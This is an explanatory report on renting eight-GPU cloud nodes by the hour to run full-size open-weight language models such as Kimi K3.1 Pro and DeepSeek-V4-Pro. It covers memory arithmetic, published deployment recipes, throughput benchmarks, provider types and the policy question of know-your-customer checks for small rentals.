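# Renting GPU nodes by the hour to run full-size open models: requirements, cost and identity checks

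## What is rented, from whom, and to run what

Large language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications at once. The biggest models need several data-centre GPUs. A server with eight of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but cloud companies rent such servers by the hour. Because the developers of some of the strongest models offer them as free downloads, anyone who can pay for a few hours of rental can copy one onto a rented server and run it. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require cloud companies to identify their customers. Whether such checks should cover rentals this small is still an open question.

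### Models and the memory they take up

Developers train a language model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its predictions improve. For a leading model, this takes thousands of GPUs and weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model, which continues a user's text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It costs far less than training, and eight GPUs can be enough for it, though nobody trains a frontier model on so few.

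An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, distinguishes open weights, which anyone may download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code. Most well-known releases include only the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the account of training data that the formal definition of open source requires. For someone who only wants to run the model, the licence matters much more than this omission. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, while its competitor Moonshot AI writes its own.

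Nearly all the very large open models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. According to the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, each of its MoE layers contains 896 small parallel networks called "experts". A routing step picks 16 of them for each token, and two more run every time. About 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are used for a given token, which is under 4%. This makes the model much faster and cheaper to run than its size suggests, but it doesn't reduce the memory required. The next token may need a different 16 experts, so all 896 have to be loaded.

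The memory a model's parameters need depends on their number format. Each parameter takes two bytes in a 16-bit format, one byte in an 8-bit format and half a byte in a 4-bit format, with some loss of accuracy at each reduction. Developers usually published models in 16 bits, so "unquantized" used to mean 16-bit, but some now publish in smaller formats. DeepSeek released its V3 model, with 671 billion parameters, in 8 bits. For the later V4-Pro, it stored the experts in 4 bits and the rest in 8, which takes roughly half the memory of a pure 8-bit release, according to the GPU rental company Lambda. Here, a "full-size" or "unquantized" model therefore means one that runs in its released precision, the format in which the developer published the weights. Versions that third parties have compressed further, such as NVIDIA's 4-bit DeepSeek-V3, which fits on four of its B200 GPUs, are not full-size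 in this sense.

GPU memory must hold a cache as well as the model's parameters. As a model processes a text, it computes intermediate results for each token and reuses them for every token that follows. Serving software stores these results in the KV cache, named for the two kinds of result, "keys" and "values", so that the GPUs don't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once, so a server with little memory left after loading the weights may be unable to handle long documents or many users. Developers have worked to shrink the cache. DeepSeek (2026) announced in September that its V4.1-Flash model needs a quarter as much GPU memory for its cache as the previous generation did.

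### The eight-GPU node

A node is a single server, and people usually rent nodes with eight data-centre GPUs to run very large models. The largest that Lambda listed in December 2025 had eight NVIDIA B200s with 180 gigabytes of memory each (1,440 gigabytes in all), 208 CPU cores, 2,900 gibibytes of system memory and 22 tebibytes of disk. Lambda's node with eight older H100s had 640 gigabytes of GPU memory.

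Eight GPUs in one node are more useful than eight in separate machines because they can exchange data faster. In the most common arrangement, tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer of the model, and the GPUs must exchange results before the next layer can begin. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, so this happens at least 93 times for every token it produces. GPUs within a node exchange data over dedicated high-speed connections, while the network between nodes is several times slower. Some companies rent out clusters for running a model across two or more nodes, but this adds cost and a good deal of trouble, so people generally use a single node when they can. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving models, and its recipe *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3* uses one node of eight NVIDIA H200s by default and also includes nodes with eight AMD chips.

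Rental is measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU rented for one hour. An eight-GPU node uses eight GPU-hours every hour, so if a provider advertises an hourly price "per GPU", the node costs eight times that price per hour.

### Three kinds of provider

Renting out raw computing power, storage or networking is known in law and business as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The hyperscalers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out GPUs among hundreds of other cloud services, mostly to organisations that already have an account with them. Neoclouds are younger companies whose main business is GPUs. The largest is CoreWeave, which has more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres and contracts worth billions with OpenAI and Meta, according to *RunPod*, by the investment research firm Sacra. Lambda is also a neocloud, but its customers can start a single machine from a web page.

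A GPU marketplace is a platform on which independent owners, called hosts, rent machines to customers. The marketplace itself owns few or none of the machines. Vast.ai is the largest, with over 17,000 GPUs from 350 hosts by Sacra's count in about late 2025. That is an average of about 49 GPUs, or six nodes, per host, though hosts surely range from someone with a single machine in a spare room to a proper data centre. *Vast.ai*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, describes a platform mainly for individual developers and hobbyists. Customers could see which country a machine was in and track a data centre by an ID number, but could not see which company ran it. When the reviewers rented a machine in Czechia, they had to guess the owner from its internet address. They had rented a container, which is a walled-off portion of a host's system, whereas Lambda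 would have given them a virtual machine with its own operating system.

RunPod falls between a conventional cloud provider and a marketplace. Its Secure Cloud offers capacity in professional data centres run by partners, with the security certifications that business customers ask for. Its Community Cloud, which is much more like a marketplace, pools spare machines from hosts RunPod has vetted. Sacra associates the Community tier with cheap consumer-grade GPUs and the Secure tier with enterprise hardware, so a customer looking for eight linked data-centre GPUs would more likely find them in the Secure tier. On a marketplace, the platform holds the customer's account and a separate host owns the machine. This makes a rule that tells "the provider" to check "the customer" harder to apply than it is with Lambda or a hyperscaler, where only one business is behind the rental.

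All of these companies sell time on broadly similar terms. With on-demand rental, the customer pays for as long as the machine runs and can stop at any time. Spot rental is cheaper, but the provider may take the machine back at short notice when someone else will pay more for it. It suits work that can pause and resume better than it suits running a very large model, because hundreds of gigabytes of weights have to be loaded again after every interruption. Reserved rental commits the customer for a fixed term, often months or a year, in return for a lower hourly rate, and usually involves signing a contract and talking to a salesperson. On-demand rentals concern policymakers most, because a new customer can start and end one within an afternoon.

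### The open-weight models of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks models on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon Ergo, released on 1 December, was the top American open model with 323.

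| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | 4 November 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | DeepSeek (China) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 13 August 2026 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon (US) | about 1.1 trillion | about 55 billion | 1 December 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | about 753 billion | about 40 billion | August 2026 |
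| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | DeepSeek (China) | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | October 2026 |

The figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro come from TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). They match those of Kimi K3, which is expected because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much additional training. Its number format is less certain. Moonshot AI's download page, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, carries an "8-bit" tag, but Kimi K3 pairs 4-bit weights with 8-bit intermediate values, so the tag does not show that the weights are 8-bit. For a model of this size, 8-bit weights would take up 1.4 trillion more bytes than 4-bit weights.

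DeepSeek has two current models, V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash. The August checkpoint of V4-Pro replaced a preview from April (NVIDIA, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, 2026). V4.1-Flash is newer and only a third of the size, but DeepSeek reports that it beats V4-Pro on benchmarks. It has 552 billion parameters, slightly below the 600 billion that marks out the very largest models. The developer of GLM-5.3 gives a headline figure of 744 billion parameters for the model family, whereas SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists about 753 billion in the published files of GLM-5.2, which has the same base model. The larger number is the one that has to fit in memory. Ergo's size comes from its label in Raschka's online gallery of models.

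The ranking of the top models depends on whose test is used. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's private software-engineering tasks (65.4 to 58.6) but much lower on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 (46.2 to 63.3). Amazon also compared Mistral Large 4, Muse Spark Open and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scored lower than both models on both tests.

How far open models trail closed ones determines what a rented node can do. Raschka found that a closed model had first matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Kimi's weights came out; for Ergo the gap was 175 days. Mozilla compared the length of task that models can complete and put the lag at a little over four months. These figures count only models that the public could use, so open models are probably further behind what the leading laboratories have in-house. The lag also looks longer in computer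 security. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on an index of hacking-related skills, at about the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months before.

### Why rent a node at all

Most people who want to use one of these models don't need to rent a node. They can use a hosted API, a service in which the developer or another company runs the model and charges by the token, and for light use this is far cheaper. One reason to rent anyway is privacy: a law firm or hospital may not want its documents to pass through a model company's systems. Another is control. Amazon said it released Ergo's weights because customers wanted to run models on their own hardware or adapt them with their own data. A hosted model can also be withdrawn. From 14 September 2026 DeepSeek answered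 requests for V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash instead, and anyone whose work depended on the older model's exact behaviour had to find another host or run the weights themselves. Renting also means that no model provider sees the prompts. The company that owns the server could in principle look inside it, but it does not routinely receive the conversation, so nobody is in a position to notice a user who asks for help with an attack, refuse the request or close the account. For most renters this is just more privacy, but it interests policymakers because the models have become capable enough to do harm. Z.ai wrote in its model card for *GLM-5.3* that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than the company expected, and that it more than doubled its predecessor's results on tests of exploiting software flaws. By October 2026, Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, saw both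 the US and Chinese governments preparing for some control over open models. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, but the company that owns the hardware has a customer account with a name or at least a payment on it.

### Know your customer

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a business identifies its customer and verifies that identity. The practice comes from banking, where it is meant to stop criminals from moving money through accounts that can't be traced to anyone. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. In its first recommendations, issued in 1990, the task force called on financial institutions to identify their clients and keep no anonymous accounts.

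The version of customer identity checks that matters for cloud computing dates from after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act directed the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens an account, and the resulting 2003 rule requires every bank to have a written Customer Identification Program (CIP). Before opening an account for an individual, the bank collects a name, date of birth, address and identification number, such as a taxpayer or passport number. It must then verify the person's identity within a reasonable time, using documents or other sources such as credit bureau records, and keep a record of how it did so. The Department of Commerce used the same idea and name when it drafted its rule for IaaS providers in 2024.

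## Memory arithmetic: which models fit on one eight-GPU node

A model fits on a node if the GPUs together have enough memory for three things:

memory needed = (parameters × bytes per parameter) + KV cache + working memory

The product in brackets is the size of the weights, which anyone can calculate from a model's description. The size of the KV cache depends on how much text the model is handling at once. Working memory is everything else the serving software keeps on the GPUs while it runs, such as buffers for half-finished calculations, and its size is hard to predict without running the model. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a recipe for one of DeepSeek's current models, uses a rule of thumb for the last two terms, adding 20% to the size of the weights.

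The other side of the comparison is what the node has to offer.

| Node | Memory per GPU | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 8×H100 | 80 GB | 640 GB |
| 8×H200 | 141 GB | 1,128 GB |
| 8×B200 | 180 GB | 1,440 GB |
| 8×B300 | 288 GB | 2,304 GB |

Sources give different memory sizes for the B200. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, gives 192 GB per GPU, or 1,536 GB for the node. Lambda lists 180 GB on the machines it rents, and the lower figure is safer for planning. Eight of AMD's MI355X chips, at 288 GB each, have the same total memory as the B300 node.

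### DeepSeek-V3, step by step

DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, R1, have the same architecture and 671 billion parameters, which DeepSeek released in 8 bits. At one byte each, the weights take 671 GB. This exceeds an H100 node's memory by 31 GB, even without any cache. An H200 node can hold the weights with 457 GB left over. It also meets the 20% rule, which puts the requirement at about 805 GB.

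Those 457 GB appear to have room for 32 conversations of the maximum length V3 accepts, 163,840 tokens. According to an analysis relayed by the AI news site 4o4-ai, V3.2, a later model in the same series, needs 83.9 gibibytes (90 GB) of cache for a text of a million tokens, or about 86 kilobytes per token. At that rate, each maximum-length V3 conversation would take up roughly 14 GB.

The true number is much lower because the GPUs duplicate the cache. vLLM describes an alternative set-up for V3 in which each of eight GPUs keeps a private cache, and estimates that this holds about eight times as much as ordinary tensor parallelism. This implies that under tensor parallelism all eight GPUs store the same cache. Each H200 has 57 GB left after loading its share of the weights, and some of that is needed for working memory, so the node can probably hold about three full-length conversations of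 163,840 tokens at once. Most conversations are far shorter, and it could hold dozens of those.

### Why "unquantized" no longer means 16 bits

Converting V3's weights to 16 bits to get the "real" model increases their size to 1,342 GB. That is too large for an H200 node and leaves only 98 GB free on a B200 node, or about 12 GB per GPU, which is very tight. Only a B300 node has comfortable room. The larger machine brings no benefit, because the 8-bit files are the original and the conversion only copies each 8-bit number into a 16-bit slot, without adding detail.

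According to NVIDIA's description of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training with 4-bit weights from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward. This means rounding the weights to the smaller format during training, so that the model learns to work well with the rounded values. Rounding the weights only after training is riskier because the model has had no chance to adjust. Moonshot had also released an earlier 4-bit model, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, and its model card is where Moonshot describes the resulting savings in memory and time as "lossless".

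On K3's discussion page at Hugging Face, where most developers publish their weights, one user asked Moonshot to release the full 16-bit model and complained that it made no sense to open only a 4-bit version. Others replied, mostly correctly, that the 4-bit version is the model. Training usually involves a more precise working copy of the weights, so Moonshot may well have a 16-bit K3. But the company trained K3 to perform well after rounding, so the more precise copy probably has little advantage, and nobody outside Moonshot can download it.

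The hardware a model needs therefore depends on its number format as well as its parameter count. A model the size of Amazon Ergo, with about 1.1 trillion parameters, would need an H200 node at 4 bits per parameter and a B200 node at 8 bits. At 16 bits, its weights would take 2,200 GB, leaving almost no room for anything else on a B300 node.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and its 49 billion active parameters

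DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, most of them in experts stored in 4 bits. NVIDIA's deployment recipe, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, lists the download as about 865 GB, compared with the 800 GB that 4 bits per parameter would take. Part of the difference comes from the parameters outside the experts, which DeepSeek stores in 8 bits. The rest comes from the 4-bit format. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so the file also stores a one-byte scale factor for each block of 32 weights. This raises the storage needed to about 0.53 bytes per weight, or 850 GB for 1.6 trillion weights.

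Only 49 billion of the parameters are active for any one token. Those would take up between 25 and 50 GB and fit on a single H100, but as with Kimi K3, the next token may need different experts. Keeping all the experts in the server's ordinary memory and copying them to the GPU as the routing step picks them would be slow. A standard connection carries about 60 GB per second, so the copying could take around half a second per token, and a long answer runs to thousands of tokens. With many users at once, the node needs nearly all the experts at nearly every step.

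Some parts of a model can be kept in ordinary memory instead of on the GPUs. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has a headline count of 552 billion parameters, which would take less than 300 GB at 0.53 bytes each, but vLLM gives the actual size as 511 GB. Most of the difference comes from two lookup tables, called Engram memory, which hold another 197 billion parameters at 8 bits each and which DeepSeek leaves out of the headline count. The model looks up sequences of two to four tokens in these tables and reads only a few rows each time, so there is very little to copy. vLLM can therefore move the tables off the GPUs without changing the model's output. V4.1-Flash then runs on four H200s, half a node, with space for about 20 million tokens of cache.

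### Context limits

An H200 node has about 263 GB left after loading V4-Pro. Even so, NVIDIA capped the context on that node at 86,016 tokens in its recipe for the preview version, citing GPU memory. The model's full context is 1,048,576 tokens.

The size of the cache alone cannot explain this. V4-Pro compresses its cache heavily. According to 4o4-ai, a million tokens take 9.62 gibibytes in 16 bits (about a ninth of what V3.2 needs) and roughly half that in the smaller formats that serving software uses. In those formats, 86,016 tokens take less than half a gigabyte, and each GPU had about 33 GB left.

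NVIDIA's recipe for V4-Pro-0813, the official August release, serves the full 1,048,576 tokens on one node of eight H200s, which confirms that the node was not the obstacle. The new checkpoint is slightly larger, at 832 gibibytes, or about 893 GB. (A gibibyte is 7% more than a gigabyte, so confusing the two can give the wrong answer when a model only just fits or just misses.) NVIDIA reports that the cache has space for about 3.1 million tokens, enough for nearly three texts of the maximum length, without using the server's ordinary memory. The recipe also has a two-node version with the same context limit, which reads prompts on one node and writes answers on the other. A million-token prompt takes minutes to read, so the full context is more useful for unattended jobs than for conversation.

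Both recipes store the cache in 8 bits, so the cache format does not explain the difference. The most likely explanation is working memory. NVIDIA described the H200 version of the earlier recipe as a secondary, best-effort option, so its engineers may not have tuned it. Working memory can be large enough to matter. When vLLM's developers tried V4.1-Flash on two AMD MI300X cards, which have 192 GB each, the weights took up about 145 gibibytes per card. vLLM reported minus 13.51 gibibytes available for the cache and failed to start. Other buffers must therefore have taken up tens of gigabytes on each card.

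With the newer recipe, an H200 node is enough to run V4-Pro at its released precision and full context length, so Lambda's stated minimum of a B200 node is too strict. Lambda ran DeepSeek's original files. NVIDIA's B200 recipe for the preview reaches a million tokens, but it uses weights that NVIDIA compressed again into its own 4-bit format, so it is not a full-size deployment.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

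The strongest open-weight model is also the hardest to fit. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would need about 1,400 GB at half a byte each, but Spheron found that Kimi K3's files take up 1,561 GB, too much for a B200 node, because they include scale factors and parts that Moonshot stores in 16 or 32 bits. It found that K3.1 Pro's files are the same size. K3.1 Pro's weights are therefore not stored in 8 bits, which the "8-bit" tag on its download page had left unclear. At 8 bits they would take 2,800 GB, more than any of these nodes can hold, and Spheron has run the model on a single B300 node.

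A B200 node is 121 GB too small to load Kimi K3 by Lambda's figure for the node's memory, or 25 GB too small by Spheron's. Either way, loading fails partway through, after the renter has paid for most of the wait. A B300 node has 743 GB to spare. Spheron has an interest in recommending B300 nodes because it rents them out, but vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) also describes eight B300s or eight MI355Xs as the easiest way to run K3.

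The cache's share of those 743 GB is harder to estimate. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 keep a fixed-size summary of each conversation, however long, and only the other 24 store data for every token. Moonshot had not published the memory used per token when Spheron wrote its guide, and Spheron advised setting aside well over 100 GB for several long conversations at once. Moonshot recommended 64 or more GPUs, but that advice is for a company serving many customers and has little to do with the minimum needed to serve one user.

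On older hardware, Moonshot AI's K3 needs several nodes. vLLM's recipe includes a version for two H200 nodes, while NVIDIA's H200 recipe uses four. K3 barely fits on four H100 nodes. Each of the 32 GPUs stores its own copy of the layers outside the experts, so the weights grow from 1,561 GB on disk to about 1,908 GB once loaded. According to Spheron, this leaves 3.6 GB per GPU for the cache. Fitting K3 on a single H200 node requires further compression. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* cuts the experts to 2.5 bits and fits on one, with a context of about 700,000 tokens, but it is not the full-size model.

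### Six models and the nodes they need

GMI Cloud, another GPU rental company, lists eight H200s for running GLM-5.1, which has 754 billion parameters, in 8 bits. GLM-5.3 is nearly the same size, so the table assumes the same format. In 16 bits, GLM-5.3 would take about 1,506 GB and need a B300 node. Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, is a borderline case for an H100 node. According to the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, the model's 4-bit weights take about 594 GB and running it takes about 640 GB, which is exactly what an H100 node has. GMI Cloud lists eight H100s as an option, but vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* recommends eight H200s, which are also the better choice for a renter who wants to use long documents.

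| Model | Format of the weights | Size of the weights | With 20% added | Smallest single node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | mostly 4-bit | 1,561 GB | 1,873 GB | 8×B300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 4-bit experts, 8-bit rest | 893 GB | 1,072 GB | 8×H200 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8-bit (assumed) | about 753 GB | 904 GB | 8×H200 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 8-bit | about 671 GB | 805 GB | 8×H200 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4-bit | about 594 GB | 713 GB | 8×H200 |
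| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 4-bit experts, mostly 8-bit rest | 511 GB | 614 GB | 8×H100 on paper |

Four of the six need an H200 node, which NVIDIA's two newer generations have already overtaken. Only Kimi K3.1 Pro requires the largest node.

The last row is marked "on paper" because 614 GB is less than 640 GB, but vLLM's recipe names an H200 node, and enough memory does not guarantee that a model will run, or run well. H100s and H200s have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so the software has to expand 4-bit weights to 16 bits during each multiplication, which keeps the memory saving but reduces speed. Software support can also change from one month to the next. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller model whose files take up only about 167 GB, fits easily on an H100 node. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash* records a deployment on eight H100s that worked with vLLM 0.26.0 and failed during start-up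 with 0.27.0.

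## Published deployments: what it takes to get a model running

Lambda's guide to running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a B200 node has four steps: launch the node, log in, paste in one long command and check that the server responds. None of them involves programming. Most of the time is spent waiting for files to copy. The hardest part is choosing the command's options, which engineers at Lambda and vLLM have already done.

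### From launch to first answer

The customer picks a B200 node in Lambda's web console and chooses an image, which is a ready-made copy of an operating system. Lambda's guide uses "GPU Base 24.04". Once the node is running, the customer connects through a terminal in the browser or over SSH, the standard way to type commands on a remote machine.

The disk has to hold the whole model. NVIDIA reserves 1,200 gibibytes for the 832-gibibyte download of V4-Pro-0813. Lambda's B200 node has more than enough space, at 22 tebibytes. On some marketplaces, though, renters set the disk size at the start and can't enlarge it later, so if they choose too small a disk, they have to start again on a new machine.

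Lambda's command starts vLLM inside a Docker container, a package that holds a program together with the libraries it needs. vLLM then downloads the weights from Hugging Face. The command passes thirteen options to vLLM, which a customer can copy without understanding them. Two keep the cache small enough for the model's full context. Several others specify how DeepSeek formats its text, so that vLLM can separate the model's reasoning from its answer. Another turns on speculative decoding, in which a small add-on guesses the next two tokens and the full model checks both at once. This saves time whenever a guess is right, and about a third of the guesses were right in Lambda's test. Older models need fewer options, and the shortest command in vLLM's recipe for DeepSeek-V3 has three.

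In Lambda's guide, the customer requests a list of models from the server once it is up. A reply proves that the server is running, but not that the model works. NVIDIA's check is better because it tests the model itself, with a prompt to calculate 17 × 23. The check allows 2,048 tokens for the reply because V4-Pro reasons first and can use up a small allowance before it reaches the answer.

The server accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so programs written for a commercial model need little more than a new address. Lambda also lists the settings that connect Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a rented node. That example uses "dummy" as the access key because the command sets no password. A customer who follows it should make sure strangers can't reach the server's port.

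### Dividing the model among eight GPUs

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the eight GPUs. It suits a single user who wants fast answers, but it duplicates the cache, which limits how many long conversations fit in memory.

Expert parallelism puts complete experts on each GPU instead of a slice of every expert, and the software sends each token to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs. Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer, so each of eight GPUs would hold 112. Most recipes for MoE models use expert parallelism for the experts and one of the other two methods for the rest of the model.

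Data parallelism gives each GPU a private cache, which lets the node hold far more conversations. Each GPU has its own copy of the layers outside the experts and serves its own share of the users, so only one GPU computes those layers for each user. vLLM recommends running a small routing program that sends each new message to the GPU that already holds the conversation's cache. If the program sent messages to each GPU in turn, the GPUs would have to process the earlier text again.

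The published guides for V4-Pro use different kinds of parallelism. Lambda uses data and expert parallelism on eight B200s and calls this the recommended arrangement. NVIDIA and the cloud company Vultr use tensor and expert parallelism on the same hardware. The better choice depends mostly on the number of simultaneous users. In vLLM's current recipe, the tuned settings for one B200 node use tensor parallelism for 1 to 14 simultaneous sessions, mixtures of tensor and data parallelism for 32 to 64, and full data parallelism for 64 to 192. Lambda's command is closer to what a busy service needs, and someone working alone would probably get faster answers with Vultr's.

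### The wait before the first answer

The download time in seconds is the size of the files in gigabytes times eight, divided by the connection speed in gigabits per second.

| Model | Size of the files | At 1 Gbit/s | At 5 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 GB | 1.5 hours | 18 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | 865 GB | 1.9 hours | 23 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 893 GB | 2.0 hours | 24 minutes |
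| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes |

NVIDIA tells users to expect the download of the V4-Pro preview to take 1.5 to 3 hours, which works out at 0.6 to 1.3 Gbit/s. The faster column is therefore optimistic for some customers, even if their server's connection can go much faster, because the speed also depends on Hugging Face and the network between it and the server.

After the download, vLLM copies the weights from disk into the GPUs and does a trial run of its calculations so that it can replay them quickly later. Estimates for this stage range from 5 minutes to several hours. NVIDIA allows up to about 90 minutes for the first launch of the preview. It expects V4-Pro-0813 to take 15 to 20 minutes on H200s, but several hours on GB200s, a newer chip that comes four to a server. Vultr estimates 5 to 10 minutes for GLM-5 or DeepSeek-V3.2 on eight GPUs. Loading 893 GB in 15 to 20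 minutes means reading 0.7 to 1 GB per second, which is slower than a single good solid-state drive. This is probably because NVIDIA's recipe keeps the weights on storage shared over a network.

A customer with a fast connection and a quick load waits about 40 minutes in total for V4-Pro's first answer. With a 1 Gbit/s connection and the full 90 minutes of loading, the wait is 3.4 hours, which uses 27 GPU-hours of rental before the first answer. Lambda's command stores the model files on the node's own disk, outside the container, so restarting vLLM repeats only the loading. Ending the rental normally erases that disk, so the next rental has to download the files again.

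Lambda's command also gives the server one hour to become ready. If that hour includes the download, the server won't be ready in time on a connection slower than about 1.9 Gbit/s. NVIDIA's recipes avoid this problem by downloading the weights separately, before starting the server.

### How fast one node runs

A node's speed can be measured by how quickly text appears for a single user or by how much text the node produces for all its users together. Increasing the total output usually slows the text for each user.

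A GPU spends much of its time reading weights from its own memory. Each B200 reads about 8 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, so eight read 64 terabytes per second. V4-Pro's active parameters take up 25 to 50 GB and must be read for each token, which limits one user to at most 1,300 to 2,600 tokens per second. Real speeds are far lower because the GPUs also have to wait for each other at every layer. Serving a second user adds little time, since the GPUs can use the weights they have just read for both. The time saved is smaller in an MoE model, where two users often need different experts, but it is still large.

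Lambda measured V4-Pro on eight B200s with 32 simultaneous requests, each with a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 2,048. The node generated 912 tokens per second, or 28.5 per user, which is around five times as fast as most people read. However, if the model reasons for 5,000 tokens before answering, the user waits nearly three minutes for the answer to begin. The average wait for the first token was 1.2 seconds, and for the slowest 1% of requests it was at least 7.1 seconds. At 912 tokens per second, a node produces about 79 million tokens a day, so one customer could keep 32 automated agents running around the clock.

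SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports results from InferenceX, a public benchmark that the firm reruns as the software changes. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, V4-Pro processed 1,599 tokens per second per GPU, including both input and output, while each user received 50 tokens per second. One token in nine is output, so eight GPUs would generate about 1,420 output tokens per second, enough for some 28 users at that speed.

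NVIDIA tested V4-Pro-0813 on H200s and GB200s using recorded sessions of AI agents. The prompts were long (a median of 64,000 tokens), the answers were short (400), and about 90% of each prompt was already cached. NVIDIA aimed for at least 50 tokens per second per user. The lower of its two eight-GPU results is for four users and almost certainly comes from the H200 node.

| Test | Hardware and model | Prompt and answer, in tokens | Simultaneous requests | Output per user, tokens/s | Total output, tokens/s |
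|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda | 8×B200, V4-Pro | 8,192 and 2,048 | 32 | 28.5 | 912 |
| SemiAnalysis | B200, V4-Pro | about 8,000 and 1,000 | about 28 (calculated) | 50 | about 1,420 for eight GPUs (calculated) |
| NVIDIA | 8×H200, V4-Pro-0813 | 64,000 and 400 (medians) | 4 | 51.8 | 171 |

SemiAnalysis' result is better than Lambda's on both measures, with the same GPUs and model. At 30 tokens per second per user, close to Lambda's figure, SemiAnalysis' best InferenceX result is equivalent to about 1,940 output tokens per second for eight GPUs, twice what Lambda got. Lambda reported a single configuration, with longer answers, while SemiAnalysis tried 154 and shows the best at each speed, including some that spread the work over several nodes. A customer who copies one configuration should expect a result closer to Lambda's. SemiAnalysis' page also lists an impossible fastest time per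 output token, 0.0 milliseconds, so its automatically compiled records need checking.

The workload can affect throughput more than the hardware does, so a throughput figure is of little use unless the workload is given. On agent sessions, SemiAnalysis reports 42,233 tokens per second per B200 for V4-Pro-0813, at 96 tokens per second per user. On the 8,000-token prompts, the figure was 1,905 at nearly the same speed per user. Agents repeatedly send the same long text, so most of the tokens counted in their sessions presumably came from the cache and needed almost no computation.

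Morph's *InferenceX, explained* quotes a run in which V4-Pro wrote 216 tokens per second for a single request on B300s, compared with 40 for each of 64 requests on B200s. The choice of software also makes a large difference to the speed one user gets. abhishek.it's *Running GLM-5.2 5x faster at 500tps with limitation* (2026) describes how a developer rented an eight-B200 node from Lambda in June 2026 and used a specialised engine, TileRT, to run GLM-5.2 in 8 bits at about 480 tokens per second, roughly five times its speed under vLLM. A single blog post is thin evidence, but SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports up to 500 tokens per second per user for the closely related GLM-5 with the same engine on a single B200 server.

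These figures also go out of date quickly. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) follows V4-Pro from its release in April and reports throughput per megawatt. At the paper's 2.17 kilowatts per GPU, and with each user receiving 50 tokens per second, that comes to about 650 tokens per second per B200 on the first day and nearly 1,100 by early June. SemiAnalysis' figure of 1,599 is from a page updated to late August. The chips had not changed, so better software made each of them roughly two and a half times as productive in four months.

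### What goes wrong

Several of the published failures come from software versions. The DeepSeek-V4-Flash deployment, for example, broke between vLLM 0.26.0 and 0.27.0, and vLLM notes that it failed with or without speculative decoding. The usual protection is to name an exact version in the command, as Vultr's recipe does. Lambda's recipe installs the latest build, so the same command can install different software from one month to the next. Staying on an old version isn't always possible, since V4-Pro-0813 needs at least vLLM 0.25.0. Newer versions can also fail. Vultr couldn't run MiniMax M2.5 on 0.16.0 and had to go back to 0.12.0.

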